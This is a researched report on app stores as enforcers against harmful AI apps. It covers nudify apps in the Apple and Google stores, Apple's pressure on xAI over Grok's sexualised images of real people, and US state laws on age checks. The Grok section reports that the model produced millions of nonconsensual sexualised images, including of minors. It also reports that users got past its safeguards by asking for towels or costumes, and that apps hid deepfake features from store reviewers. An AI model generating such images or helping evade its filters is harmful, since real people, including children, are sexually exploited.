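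The measures do not require stores to publish how many apps they refuse, and they leave penalties for stores that fail to check to other laws, so the effect of Article 7 is hard to judge from outside. The regulator does enforce its AI rules in general. In June 2025, before the labelling duty began, it announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and the small programs that run inside messaging services. That figure combines unregistered services with fraud, undressing tools and other violations, so it does not measure how much the stores' own checks contributed.

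App stores are effective enforcers in China partly because the state has closed off other ways to get apps that the stores refuse, so users have fewer alternatives than Americans or Europeans. Google Play does not operate in mainland China, but phone makers such as Huawei and Xiaomi run large Android stores under the same duties. The government blocks many foreign websites, and Apple has removed VPN apps and news apps from *The New York Times* from its Chinese store.

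### Speed, legal certainty and abuse

The fastest removal had the least law behind it.

| Case | Basis | Time until removal | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Statute with penalties | About nine months after the law passed | Court challenge before the deadline |
| ICEBlock | Public demand by an official | Same day | Lawsuit against officials afterwards |
| DeepSeek in South Korea | Recommendation to the developer | About two weeks after the first questions | Negotiation with the regulator |
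| DeepSeek in Germany | Notice the stores could reject | Not removed by the end of 2025 | Complaint by the regulator to the stores |
| Unregistered AI apps in China | Standing duty on stores | Before listing, for new apps | Little independent review |

TikTok had nine months to make its case and was heard by two courts, while Aaron had no hearing before Apple removed ICEBlock. Nine months could be far too long to leave a dangerous AI app available. South Korea's approach took two weeks, but it worked because DeepSeek wanted to come back, and an anonymous developer of undressing apps has no such reason to negotiate. If a regulator could order a short suspension, followed quickly by a court hearing, it could act almost as fast as Bondi did and would still have to defend its reasons.

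The TikTok statute was precise about dates, duties and penalties, but its enforcement was unpredictable, and for a year the stores had to rely on written promises that nobody would enforce it. A president who can suspend a penalty of hundreds of billions of dollars can also threaten to restore it, which gives him leverage over Apple and Google in matters unrelated to TikTok. The duty China imposes on the stores is more predictable for them, although developers cannot always tell which answers the regulator will consider political.

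Sethi argues that more competition would remedy abuse, because officials now need to frighten only two companies. Rival stores would have helped ICEBlock, but they would help the maker of an undressing app just as much, so protecting against censorship this way would weaken safety enforcement. The EU has required Apple to allow other stores, but Apple still reviews every iPhone app before it can run, including apps from rival stores. The ACLU of Maine warns that a government could also press Apple to use that review to block apps.

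An easier change would be for Apple to disclose more. It already publishes the number of apps it removes in response to formal government demands. It could also record removals that follow informal requests, and tell the developer which official asked and on what grounds. Aaron learned of the attorney general's part in his case only because she boasted about it.

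## Apps that undress people in photographs

Undressing apps use AI to turn a photograph of a real person into a fake nude or sexualised image. Apple and Google had banned these apps before any court or regulator ordered them to, but in 2026 researchers repeatedly found dozens of them in both stores. Few people dispute the companies' right to ban the apps, so the case mainly tests how well they enforce their own rule.

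### The first count

Google bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even if the developer calls the app a prank. It also bans sexually suggestive poses by people who are nude or "minimally clothed". In January 2026 Apple relied on a broader ban on "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and on anything "just plain creepy". Both companies' rules clearly cover an app advertised as an undressing tool, but they are harder to apply to a photo editor whose description never mentions nudity but which removes a woman's clothes if a user asks.

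The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, published that month, found apps of both kinds. The project, a persistent critic of large technology companies, is the research arm of the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). Its researchers searched both stores and tested dozens of the top results, then added apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC shared with them. They used AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. They uploaded a picture of a clothed woman to each image or video generator and asked it to undress her, and they checked whether face-swapping apps would put her face on a nude body.

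Researchers found 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, or 64 different apps, since 38 were in both. They used only free features, and if an app had none, they judged it by the templates on its home screen. They also counted apps that would put a woman in a bikini but not show her naked, so the total is higher than the number of apps that produced nudes.

AppMagic, an analytics firm, estimated that the apps had drawn 705 million downloads and earned $117 million over their lifetimes. These figures cover all uses of the apps. One app, with more than ten million downloads, also made talking avatars and dance videos, and many of its users may never have tried to undress anyone.

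A separate study makes it unlikely that the project's hostility to the companies explains its results. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown manually tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores, according to Indicator's report on their working paper. They could make nonconsensual nudes with 109 (70%) of the apps. Another 16 blocked some attempts but not all.

Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps in the January study and warned other developers to fix theirs. The project counted 27 removals by Apple. Google removed 31 apps. Each store removed a little over half the apps on its list soon after receiving the list.

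Some developers repaired their apps instead. The Polish maker of a clothes-fitting app with more than ten million downloads admitted the fault and released a corrected Android version the same day, but said the iPhone version would take longer. Two other apps no longer produced nudes when the researchers retested them in April, but both still produced bikini pictures. For a general-purpose photo editor, repair is better than removal because it takes the feature away from would-be abusers while letting lawful users keep the app.

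There is real disagreement about whether the rule covers bikini pictures. A lawyer for one app told the researchers that Google had investigated it after the January study and found it fully compliant. Another developer said that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". That is a reasonable defence of someone editing a picture of herself, but a poor one of a boy editing a picture of a classmate without her consent. An app cannot tell from the photograph whether the person in it consented.

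### Search suggestions and advertisements

In April the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* looked at how people find these apps. Using new accounts with no history, the researchers ran seven searches in each store and tested the first ten results from each search. About 40% of the apps they found could undress women or show them scantily clad: 18 of 46 in Apple's store and 20 of 49 on Google Play. The researchers chose terms that a person looking for such an app might use, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary searches.

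The stores also helped people find more undressing apps. As the researchers typed, both stores suggested further searches, some of which led to more of these apps. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for one. On Google Play, two searches displayed a row of dozens of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic. One offered to turn a portrait of a real person into a scene of forced sex.

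Apple can plausibly say that it may miss a few bad apps in a catalogue of more than two million. It has less excuse for the advertisements, since it sells and places every ad in its store and has a rule against promoting "adult-oriented themes". An employee could search for a few sexual terms each morning and check which apps had paid to appear. Google also had earlier warning. 404 Media's *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows* mentions 2024 reporting on advertisements for such services in Google's search results.

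After this study, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. Neither company explained how the apps had passed review or what it did with the money it earned from apps that broke its rules.

One developer's reply helps explain how an app can pass review. His chatbot and photo editor sent pictures to xAI's Grok model, and he said he "had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". He then tightened the moderation settings and raised the app's age rating. If he was telling the truth, a reviewer could not have learned about this capability from his description of the app. The capability was in another company's model, and a server-side change could add or remove it.

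### Accounts for a 13-year-old

The Tech Transparency Project published its third study, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), on 19 October. The researchers created two accounts in each store for an imaginary 13-year-old American boy, one with parental controls turned on. They ran 14 searches and tested the first 15 results. By then Apple had blocked five of those searches and Google four, but searches for ordinary editing tools still returned apps that could undress people.

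Across the four accounts the researchers found 135 different apps. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) gives the results for each account:

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Without parental controls | 61 apps | 47 apps |
| With parental controls | 24 apps | 51 apps |

Parental controls made a large difference in Apple's store but no useful difference in Google's. Many of these developers had described their apps as suitable for children, and the age ratings reflected that. One face-swapping app was rated for ages four and up, although its advertisement showed a woman performing a sex act. The researchers used a linked parent's account to approve every download the age rating allowed, so the results apply to parents who trust the ratings.

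The 135 apps again included some that only added bikinis or lingerie, and the project did not say how many could make full nudes. Apple objected that some of the apps were mainstream photo and video editors that could not undress anyone.

That objection also applies to the study's most quoted number, $3.9 billion, which is AppMagic's estimate of the worldwide revenue of all 135 apps. It doesn't measure the stores' share or the amount people paid for undressing features. The apps were downloaded 5.5 billion times in total, an average of about 41 million each, compared with 11 million each in January. These totals suggest that a few very popular general editors account for much of the money.

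In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026), Jenna Sherman, campaign director at the feminist advocacy group UltraViolet, writes that Apple and Google themselves made $3.9 billion from these apps. At a 30% commission, the stores' share of $3.9 billion in app revenue would be at most about $1.2 billion, and most of that may have come from ordinary photo editing. Sherman gives Grok as an example, but the Tech Transparency Project had left Grok out of its April count because the app blocked attempts to undress women in uploaded pictures.

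By 28 September, Apple had removed 25 of the apps and Google had removed six. The project did not ask Apple for comment until mid-October, so the stores seem to have found some of these apps without the project's list. This is better enforcement than the earlier studies would suggest, but most of the 135 apps remained in the stores.

The removed apps still worked on the researchers' phones. Bot Mutiny's *Researchers' 13-Year-Old Test Accounts Downloaded 135 'Nudify' Apps From Apple and Google* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes a mother in Pennsylvania who learned in December 2025 that a student at her daughter's school had used an editing app to make sexual videos of her daughter and five other girls. Police later charged him with harassment. When the mother returned to the App Store to take screenshots, the app was gone, but her copy still worked and she was still paying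 for the subscription. In April, months after the boy made the videos, the Tech Transparency Project had found Apple advertising the same app.

A store that handles an app's subscriptions could cancel them when it removes the app. This would cut off the developer's income from existing customers, though it would not delete any videos. Disabling the app on people's phones would go further. That would be easy to justify for an app whose only serious use is abuse, but much harder for a general editor in which people have stored their work.

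### Apps that change after review

Apple announced new rules on 16 October, three days after the project asked it for comment. Apps must now prevent and remove nonconsensual intimate imagery, including images made with AI. Apple also tightened its rule against "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" to make clear that developers may not conceal an app's purpose during review and reveal it after approval, a tactic Apple calls "bait-and-switch".

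Sherman correctly objects that Apple had already prohibited undressing apps. But the new wording improves on "just plain creepy" because it identifies the problem as a lack of consent, rather than sex or bad taste, and makes developers of general photo editors responsible for preventing abuse. It does not give Apple a new way to discover what an app does after approval.

Two weeks later Wired published an investigation, drawing on research by the nonprofit AI Forensics, into a network of apps that posed as pet-portrait makers, language tutors and workout coaches. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout* (2026) explains that each app contacted a server that controlled whether it displayed the ordinary version, which a reviewer would have seen, or a sexual deepfake generator.

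Headlines about "hundreds" of apps can overstate how many were available at once. According to Bot Mutiny, Wired's figure of more than 400 counts web domains as well as apps. AI Forensics found 444 app records in the settings of related websites, but most were not in the stores at the same time. On 11 September, the researchers could find 27 on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store, according to *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), a report for a Taiwanese news site.

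Apple removed 19 apps after Wired sent it the domains they used. Apple said that the apps had followed its rules at review and that the developers had later changed the web pages the apps loaded. Checks before approval would not have caught this server-side change. Google had already removed most of the apps by the time Wired asked, which suggests that it had found them itself or that someone else had warned it.

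The operators could afford to lose apps because a new developer account costs $99 a year from Apple or a single $25 fee from Google, provided they could pass the identity check. They attracted customers through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta says it banned the operator in 2025, yet AI Forensics identified more than 84,000 advertisements matching the network's pattern from January 2026 onwards. Meta has since acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising.

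The domains were a better target than the apps, because the network's apps shared much of their web infrastructure. Each time an app store removes an app, it could look for others that connect to the same servers. It could also recheck a sample of approved photo apps from ordinary customers' accounts, since reviewers using an account that the developer recognises as Apple's would see only the pet portraits.

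### Officials' letters and California's AB 621

In January, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked the app stores to remove X and Grok. They later questioned technology companies about undressing apps in stores and online advertisements more generally. On 16 July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent cease-and-desist letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026).

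A city attorney can demand that a company remove an app and sue if it refuses, but cannot order the removal. The headline *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action against* (Tate, 2026) wrongly describes the letters as an order. Pal (2026) reported in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* that Apple had removed several apps by 18 July.

Chiu's letters were informal pressure, like the attorney general's demand that Apple remove ICEBlock. But he identified particular apps whose main harm is already unlawful, and California had recently passed a law he could use in court.

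That law, AB 621, took effect in January 2026. California already let victims sue people who make and share fake sexual images of them. AB 621 extends liability to anyone who knowingly or recklessly helps those people do so. If a company that provides services to a deepfake pornography business receives evidence of what the business does and fails to cut it off within 30 days, the law presumes that the company is liable. Victims can claim up to $250,000. Public prosecutors can seek $25,000 for each violation, or $50,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

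The 30-day period suits a store well because it requires Apple only to act on good evidence from somebody else. If Apple had to discover every bad app in advance, it would be tempted to ban AI photo editors altogether. Apple would find it hard to claim ignorance after receiving a prosecutor's letter that lists eight apps and explains what they do. The presumption is less useful against a popular editor with one badly guarded feature, because its maker can deny that it runs a deepfake pornography business at all. It also works slowly against a network that can replace an app within 30 days.

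### The money at stake

Apple and Google profit from undressing apps, and campaigners often say this is why their stores tolerate the apps, but the sums are small for companies of this size. If the $117 million in the January study is what customers paid, a 30% commission would have given Apple and Google at most about $35 million between them over the apps' lifetimes. Apple's revenue in 2024 averaged more than that every hour. Advertising would add to the stores' income from the apps, but no public figure shows how much.

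AB 621 could cost Apple more, depending on what a court counts as a violation. If each app is one violation, the eight apps in Chiu's letter to Apple would cost it $200,000 at the standard rate, too little to deter it. If each image is one violation, the penalties for 1,400 images, which a popular app could produce in an afternoon, would cancel out the $35 million.

Better checking need not be expensive. If reviewers had spent ten more minutes on each of the 9.1 million submissions Apple reviewed in 2025, at $50 an hour, the extra work would have cost about $76 million. If one submission in 20 came from an app that edits pictures of people, testing just those would have cost less than $4 million. These assumptions are illustrative, but they suggest that Apple can afford to test the relevant apps for openly available undressing features, as a small nonprofit did. Finding features that developers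 hide would cost more, because someone would have to keep checking after approval.

Greed for commissions therefore does not explain the stores' record well. They removed apps quickly once outsiders gave them a list, which they would have had less reason to do if they valued the income. Neglect fits the evidence better, since this is a clear case of the weak private incentives that Kraakman described.

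The larger sum in the October study, $3.9 billion, suggests a different financial motive. If popular general editors earned most of it, the stores could lose up to $1.2 billion in commissions by treating every editor that can be misused as an undressing app. They have good reason to ask developers to fix these apps before removing them, and lawful users have reason to prefer that too. But a store that gives a large developer time to fix its app should set a deadline, and neither Apple nor Google has published one.

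### Payments and immunity

Even if AB 621 applies to a store, federal law may protect it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, with which Congress overrode the ruling against Prodigy, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It also overrides conflicting state laws. Apple and Google could argue that an app is information provided by its developer, so California cannot punish them for listing it.

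Payments are the most promising way around a Section 230 defense, because a store that sells a subscription is doing more than publishing. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a city rule that barred rental websites from completing bookings for unregistered homes. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the booking transactions, although the websites remained free to publish any listing.

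In a case closer to the app stores' situation, players sued Apple, Google and Meta over casino-style games that sold virtual chips, alleging that the companies took 30% of the proceeds from illegal gambling. In 2022 Judge Edward Davila, in California, held that Section 230 protected the companies' decisions to host and promote the games, but not their processing of payments. He let the payment claims go ahead again in 2025 and allowed the companies to appeal immediately.

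The comparison only partly helps victims of undressing apps. The players argued that selling the chips was itself illegal. Buying credits in a photo editor is lawful, and the wrong comes later, when the customer makes or shares an image of someone who did not agree to it. A victim would therefore have to show that the store knowingly helped with that wrong by taking the payment. She could do so most easily if the paid feature was undressing and the store kept collecting money after a prosecutor had warned it. Her claim would be much weaker if the app was a general photo editor or the store had received no warning. It would fail if the app had made the image for free, as many of the apps did in the January and April tests.

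She might also point to the store's own promotion of the app. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. The same argument could apply to a store's search suggestions and advertisements, although other courts have taken a narrower view and the decision does not bind judges in California.

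State attorneys general have so far preferred to sue the company behind the AI rather than the app stores. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which owns xAI, in November 2026 over sexualised images from Grok. In May, UltraViolet Action and more than 50 other organisations had asked attorneys general to investigate the app stores and take legal action against them. On 3 December, Sherman was still urging attorneys general to hold the stores accountable.

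Victims can argue that an app store is liable for processing an undressing app's payments, but competition law could weaken that argument before a court decides it. If regulators allow the app to take payments outside the store, a victim can no longer sue the store for processing them.

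## Apple's dispute with xAI over Grok

In January 2026 Apple privately threatened to remove the chatbot Grok from the App Store because Grok was making sexualised images of real people. This is the clearest known case of an app store pressing a major AI company to change its product. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, developed Grok and also owned the social network X. xAI became part of Musk's SpaceX that February and now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.

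### How people made the images, and how many

People could use Grok through its account on X, a separate app or a website. On X, anyone could reply to a photograph of a woman they didn't know, tag Grok's account and ask it to put her in a bikini. Grok then posted the edited picture publicly. According to a lawsuit cited in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), image editing became available to all users in December 2025. Demand rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

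The best estimate of the scale comes from a *New York Times* investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters used two AI models to screen 525,000 of the later images, one for women and one for sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

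The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that Musk had sued, estimated about three million sexualised images from a random sample of 20,000 images. Its figure covers 11 days, includes men and children, and counts anyone in swimwear or underwear. Neither estimate accounts for consent, so some of the images may show people who asked for them, as Musk did. The Center extrapolated its widely quoted figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children from 101 in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and guessing ages from pictures adds more uncertainty.

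In a third count, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on Grok's account over one day, similar in scale to the roughly 8,300 an hour implied by the *Times* estimate. Five leading websites for such images produced 79 an hour between them. UltraViolet (2026) cited Oh's work in a letter to Apple and Google.

### The senators' letter and Apple's reply

On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. The next day Senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok until Musk fixed the problem. Wyden complained that the new limit only made users "pay for the privilege", according to The Record's *Lawmakers call on app stores to remove Grok, X over sexualized deepfakes*.

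Apple has long defended its control over iPhone apps, in public and in court, by saying that its store is safer than direct downloads. The senators wrote that ignoring Grok would undermine that claim. The press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, also contrasts Apple and Google's inaction with how quickly they had removed apps for reporting immigration officers.

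Apple did not comment publicly. It answered the senators on 30 January, and the answer became public only in April, when NBC News obtained it. Apple wrote that it had contacted the teams behind both apps after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage. It had found both in breach of its guidelines and told them to produce a plan for better moderation. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes the letter at length and gives this order of events:

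1. xAI submitted an update, and Apple rejected it because the "changes didn't go far enough".
2. xAI submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok had not. It rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app.
3. xAI made further changes, and Apple approved Grok as "substantially improved".

The guideline Apple applied prohibits "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Apple had no specific rule on nonconsensual images until October.

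Apple had reason to make itself look firm, because it was writing to senators who had accused it of ignoring the problem. But inventing two rejections in a letter to Congress would have been reckless, and xAI could easily have exposed the lie. After the NBC report, X issued a statement that lists its safeguards and does not contradict Apple. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* reprints the statement.

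Much less is known about Google. It received the same letter from the senators, and its rules against undressing apps were more explicit than Apple's, but it does not seem to have disclosed warning xAI or rejecting any updates.

### What xAI changed, and what testers found

X announced a broader restriction on 14 January. Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and this applied to all users worldwide, including paying subscribers. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that Grok would also refuse to generate such pictures in places where they are illegal.

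A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover the app or the website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions reports that the app was still undressing real people in images.

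In April, NBC News found far fewer images than in January but documented dozens from the previous month. Some users had asked for towels, sports bras or skintight superhero costumes to get around the safeguards. In the Tech Transparency Project's tests that month, the Grok app would not undress women, but a smaller developer's photo editor still could, using Grok's model.

### How much of this was Apple's doing

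Apple was only one of several parties pressing xAI that month.

| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | X limits image generation by Grok's account to paying users |
| 9 | The senators write to Apple and Google |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X announces the broader restriction |
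| 23 | 35 attorneys general write to xAI; Malaysia restores access |
| By 30 | Apple has rejected two submissions, threatened removal and approved a later version of Grok |

MacRumors goes too far in calling Apple "the instigator of the changes". News reports of Apple's letter do not date the rejections, so nobody outside the companies can match them with xAI's announcements. Publicity and early questions from regulators could alone explain xAI's 8 January limit. That limit came before the bans in Malaysia and Indonesia, although Rankin presents it as a response to them.

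By 14 January two countries had cut off xAI's access and others were investigating it. Its decision to block some images only where they are illegal looks like a response to governments rather than to Apple, whose guideline against upsetting content does not depend on local law. The bans also gave xAI a reason to negotiate, since Malaysia restored access after X described its new safety measures.

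Apple's influence is easier to see in the Grok app than in X. Most of the publicity concerned pictures posted on X, where anyone could count them, but Apple judged the two apps separately and kept rejecting Grok after it was satisfied with X. The Grok app would reportedly still undress people in images on 22 January, but by April it refused the Tech Transparency Project's requests to do so. Apple's final approval may have come between those dates.

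This makes it likely, but does not prove, that Apple's threat improved the app. The 35 attorneys general had also demanded that Grok stop making the images, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating* (2026). By 19 March xAI had restricted the image generator in the app and on the website to paying subscribers, which alone would have reduced casual misuse. Apple has not explained how the approved version differed from the two it rejected.

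Apple says that complaints and news coverage prompted it to make the threat. Without the public count of images on X, Apple might have treated Grok like the obscure undressing apps that it left in the store until researchers sent it a list of them.

### Refusing an update and threatening removal

Grok generates images on xAI's computers, so when Apple refused an update, the version people already had kept working with the same model. The refusal alone did not stop Grok from generating any images. If the update contained a partial fix, such as hiding a button or adding a warning, the refusal delayed that fix. The refusal hurt xAI only by holding up new features and bug fixes.

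xAI also did not need Apple's permission to make Grok safer, because it could tighten the filters on its own computers at any time. It could loosen them just as easily after Apple's approval.

The threat of removal was stronger because it put Grok's growth at risk. SpaceX reported that about 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features in March 2026, out of about 550 million on Grok and X combined (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Losing new downloads on every iPhone would have made it much harder for Grok to compete with ChatGPT for users. Removal would also have shown parents, advertisers and regulators that Apple considered the app unacceptable, just as xAI was trying to persuade governments to lift their bans.

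Apple's power had limits, though. The reported warning covered only the Grok app, so people could still have used Grok through X or Grok's website, while ICEBlock's users had no such alternatives. Removing the app was also risky for Apple because Musk's lawyers would probably have called it retaliation for xAI's existing lawsuit, which alleged that Apple favoured ChatGPT in the App Store (Nusca, 2025, *xAI sues Apple and OpenAI*).

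Because Grok runs on xAI's servers, a filter change made to satisfy Apple can also protect people who use Android phones or the website, if xAI applies it to everyone. Google may therefore have benefited from Apple's threat without making its own. But xAI could apply a stricter filter to the iPhone app alone, and only a test comparing the versions would reveal this.

### Quiet pressure or special treatment

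Apple's defenders can point out that it got xAI to make Grok safer within weeks without taking the app away from anyone. Most people do not use Grok to make undressed images of strangers. Removal would have stopped new customers from getting a lawful chatbot, while people who already had the app could have kept making such images. A private warning also let xAI comply without publicly backing down, which may have mattered because its owner had called the British government "fascist" for considering a ban on X.

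Some MacRumors readers complained that Apple would have treated a small developer less gently, and there is evidence for this. Apple removed ICEBlock the day the attorney general demanded it, and removed 28 undressing apps soon after researchers reported them. But it also let some other developers fix their apps. The clearer difference is that xAI failed review twice over a serious and widely reported harm and still kept its app in the store.

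Apple's decision to give xAI time to fix Grok is easier to defend than its secrecy. The developer of a general chatbot deserves a chance to fix one dangerous feature, but people were entitled to know that Apple had found the app in breach of its rules. For up to three weeks, a parent looking at Grok's App Store page had no way to learn this. Researchers could not check the fix against Apple's demands because nobody had published them. Browser makers had published their reasons for distrusting Entrust and still gave its customers time to switch. Apple could at least have published its findings when it approved the final version, since doing so could no longer disrupt negotiations.

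### The lawsuits

Governments can enforce ordinary law against a company like xAI, but slowly. Baltimore sued in March under its consumer protection ordinance (City of Baltimore, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, ten months after Apple approved the repaired app.

The two states accuse the company of designing Grok badly and misleading consumers about its safety. Virginia says Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and told it that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a child. It also calls X's January promises deceptive because users could still make the images through the separate app and website. Oregon says Grok lacked adequate testing before release, filters on requests and results, and outside evaluation, all of which it describes as standard in the industry.

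Some of Oregon's evidence is ambiguous. Reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to the national clearinghouse rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. Either more abuse or better detection could explain the rise. Oregon's stronger evidence is that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still publicly accessible on X at least a week after the researchers identified them.

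Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, and both states want xAI to give up its gains from the conduct. They also want court orders against further violations, which would bind xAI in a way that Apple's approval does not. xAI replies that it acted promptly in January, that it now screens every request and finished image, and that the people who made the pictures deliberately evaded its safeguards.

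Neither state sued Apple or Google. Apple's letter could still matter in court, because it suggests that xAI knew in January that its first fixes were inadequate. If the cases reach discovery, the states could also demand xAI's correspondence with Apple, which would show what Apple asked for and how much of it xAI did.

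## Age checks in app stores and operating systems

Several American states want app stores and operating systems to find out how old their users are and send apps an age signal, which gives the user's age bracket, such as 13 to 15. This is easier than deciding whether Grok had become safe enough, because it only requires information about the customer. But many parents worry about what a companion chatbot, an AI character designed for friendship or romance, may tell a lonely teenager. An age signal affects what the chatbot says only if the developer uses it.

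### Four state laws

In 2025 Utah, Texas and Louisiana each passed an App Store Accountability Act, which makes stores verify ages and ask parents before a minor downloads any app. California's lighter system lets whoever sets up a device state the user's age without proof.

| | Store or operating system must | Developer must | Penalty | Start, and status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Verify ages for new accounts; get a parent's consent for each download or purchase | Rate the app; check the user's age bracket and consent | Up to $10,000 per violation | Planned for 1 January 2026; in force since 28 May during an appeal |
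| Utah | Do the same, and check existing accounts within a year | Check bracket and consent; base initial safety settings on the lowest age indicated | At least $1,000 per violation, paid to the family | 6 May 2027 |
| Louisiana | Verify ages for new accounts; get consent for downloads and many pre-installed apps | Check bracket and consent; enforce age limits and its own safety settings | Up to $10,000 per violation, after 45 days to fix it | 1 July 2027 |
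| California | Ask for the user's age at setup; send the bracket to apps | Request the signal and treat it as knowledge of the user's age | Up to $2,500 per affected child, or $7,500 if intentional | 1 January 2027 |

Alabama has a similar law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026).

Utah's penalty is weaker than it looks because, under the Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026), only a harmed child or the child's parent can sue, and only over a few prohibited acts, such as enforcing a contract against a minor without a parent's consent. Nobody can sue a store under the act simply for checking ages badly. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Apple and Google,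 sued Utah's attorney general in February 2026 to stop him enforcing the original law. In March the legislature took away his power to enforce it, and the lawsuit ended.

Utah and Louisiana also deleted exemptions for certain emergency apps, including crisis hotlines, which Texas still lets minors download without parental consent. Alston & Bird suggest that Louisiana may have wanted to avoid the objection that exempting particular kinds of apps regulates speech based on its content. If so, the change may help the law in court. But a teenager hiding self-harm from her parents may need their permission to install a crisis app.

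### The Texas lawsuit and the federal bill

Judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas law on 23 December 2025, in lawsuits brought by CCIA and a students' group. He compared it to a law requiring every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door, and to ask a parent's permission before a teenager could enter and again before she could buy a book (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). Pitman applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to have a compelling reason for restricting speech and to use the least restrictive means.

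The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, let the state enforce the law during the appeal. In an order of 4 June, it reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even if the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. A state has more freedom to regulate commercial speech and only has to show a reasonable fit between its goal and its rule. One of the three judges agreed with the result but did not join the reasoning.

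On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to intervene. On 4 August the appeals court heard argument on whether an app store is more like a bookstore or a shopping mall (Swift, 2026, *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law*). The judges seemed to be considering whether to send the case back to Pitman, who would then weigh the law's constitutional uses against its unconstitutional ones. They do not appear to have ruled by early December.

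The shopping-mall comparison works well for in-app purchases and for contracts that let a company sell a child's data, but less well for a free news app that collects no data, which also requires a parent's consent in Texas. NetChoice (2026), another technology trade group, argues in a brief that many Americans reach fully protected speech through apps. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Texas require age checks on pornographic websites, but states may already keep that material from minors, while the app store law covers almost every app.

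Congress has not settled the matter. Senator Mike Lee's federal App Store Accountability Act went to a Senate committee on 1 May 2025, the last step listed in My Democracy's *Should App Stores Verify Users' Ages and Get Parental Consent for Minors?*. In June 2026 the House passed a broader package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117. The package left out a "duty of care" that senators consider essential, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes a competing Senate measure as another obstacle. *Little Agreement on AV Bills as U.S. House Advances KIDS Act* (McGrady, 2026) reports that Republicans, who control both chambers, also disagree about how to verify ages.

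### A 15-year-old installs a companion chatbot

Suppose a 15-year-old in Texas gets her first phone and wants a companion chatbot. Under the Texas Legislature's *App Store Accountability Act*, this should happen:

1. She creates an account with the app store. The store verifies her age by a "commercially reasonable" method and puts her in the bracket for ages 13 to 15.
2. The store links her account to a parent's account, after verifying that the parent is an adult with legal authority over her.
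3. She tries to install the chatbot. The store shows her parent the app's age rating, the reasons for it, what personal data the app collects and how the developer protects the data. The parent has to approve this particular app, because the law forbids blanket consent.
4. The app asks the store about her and receives her age bracket and confirmation that her parent agreed. It does not need her name or date of birth.
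5. The developer checks both pieces of information before letting her in.

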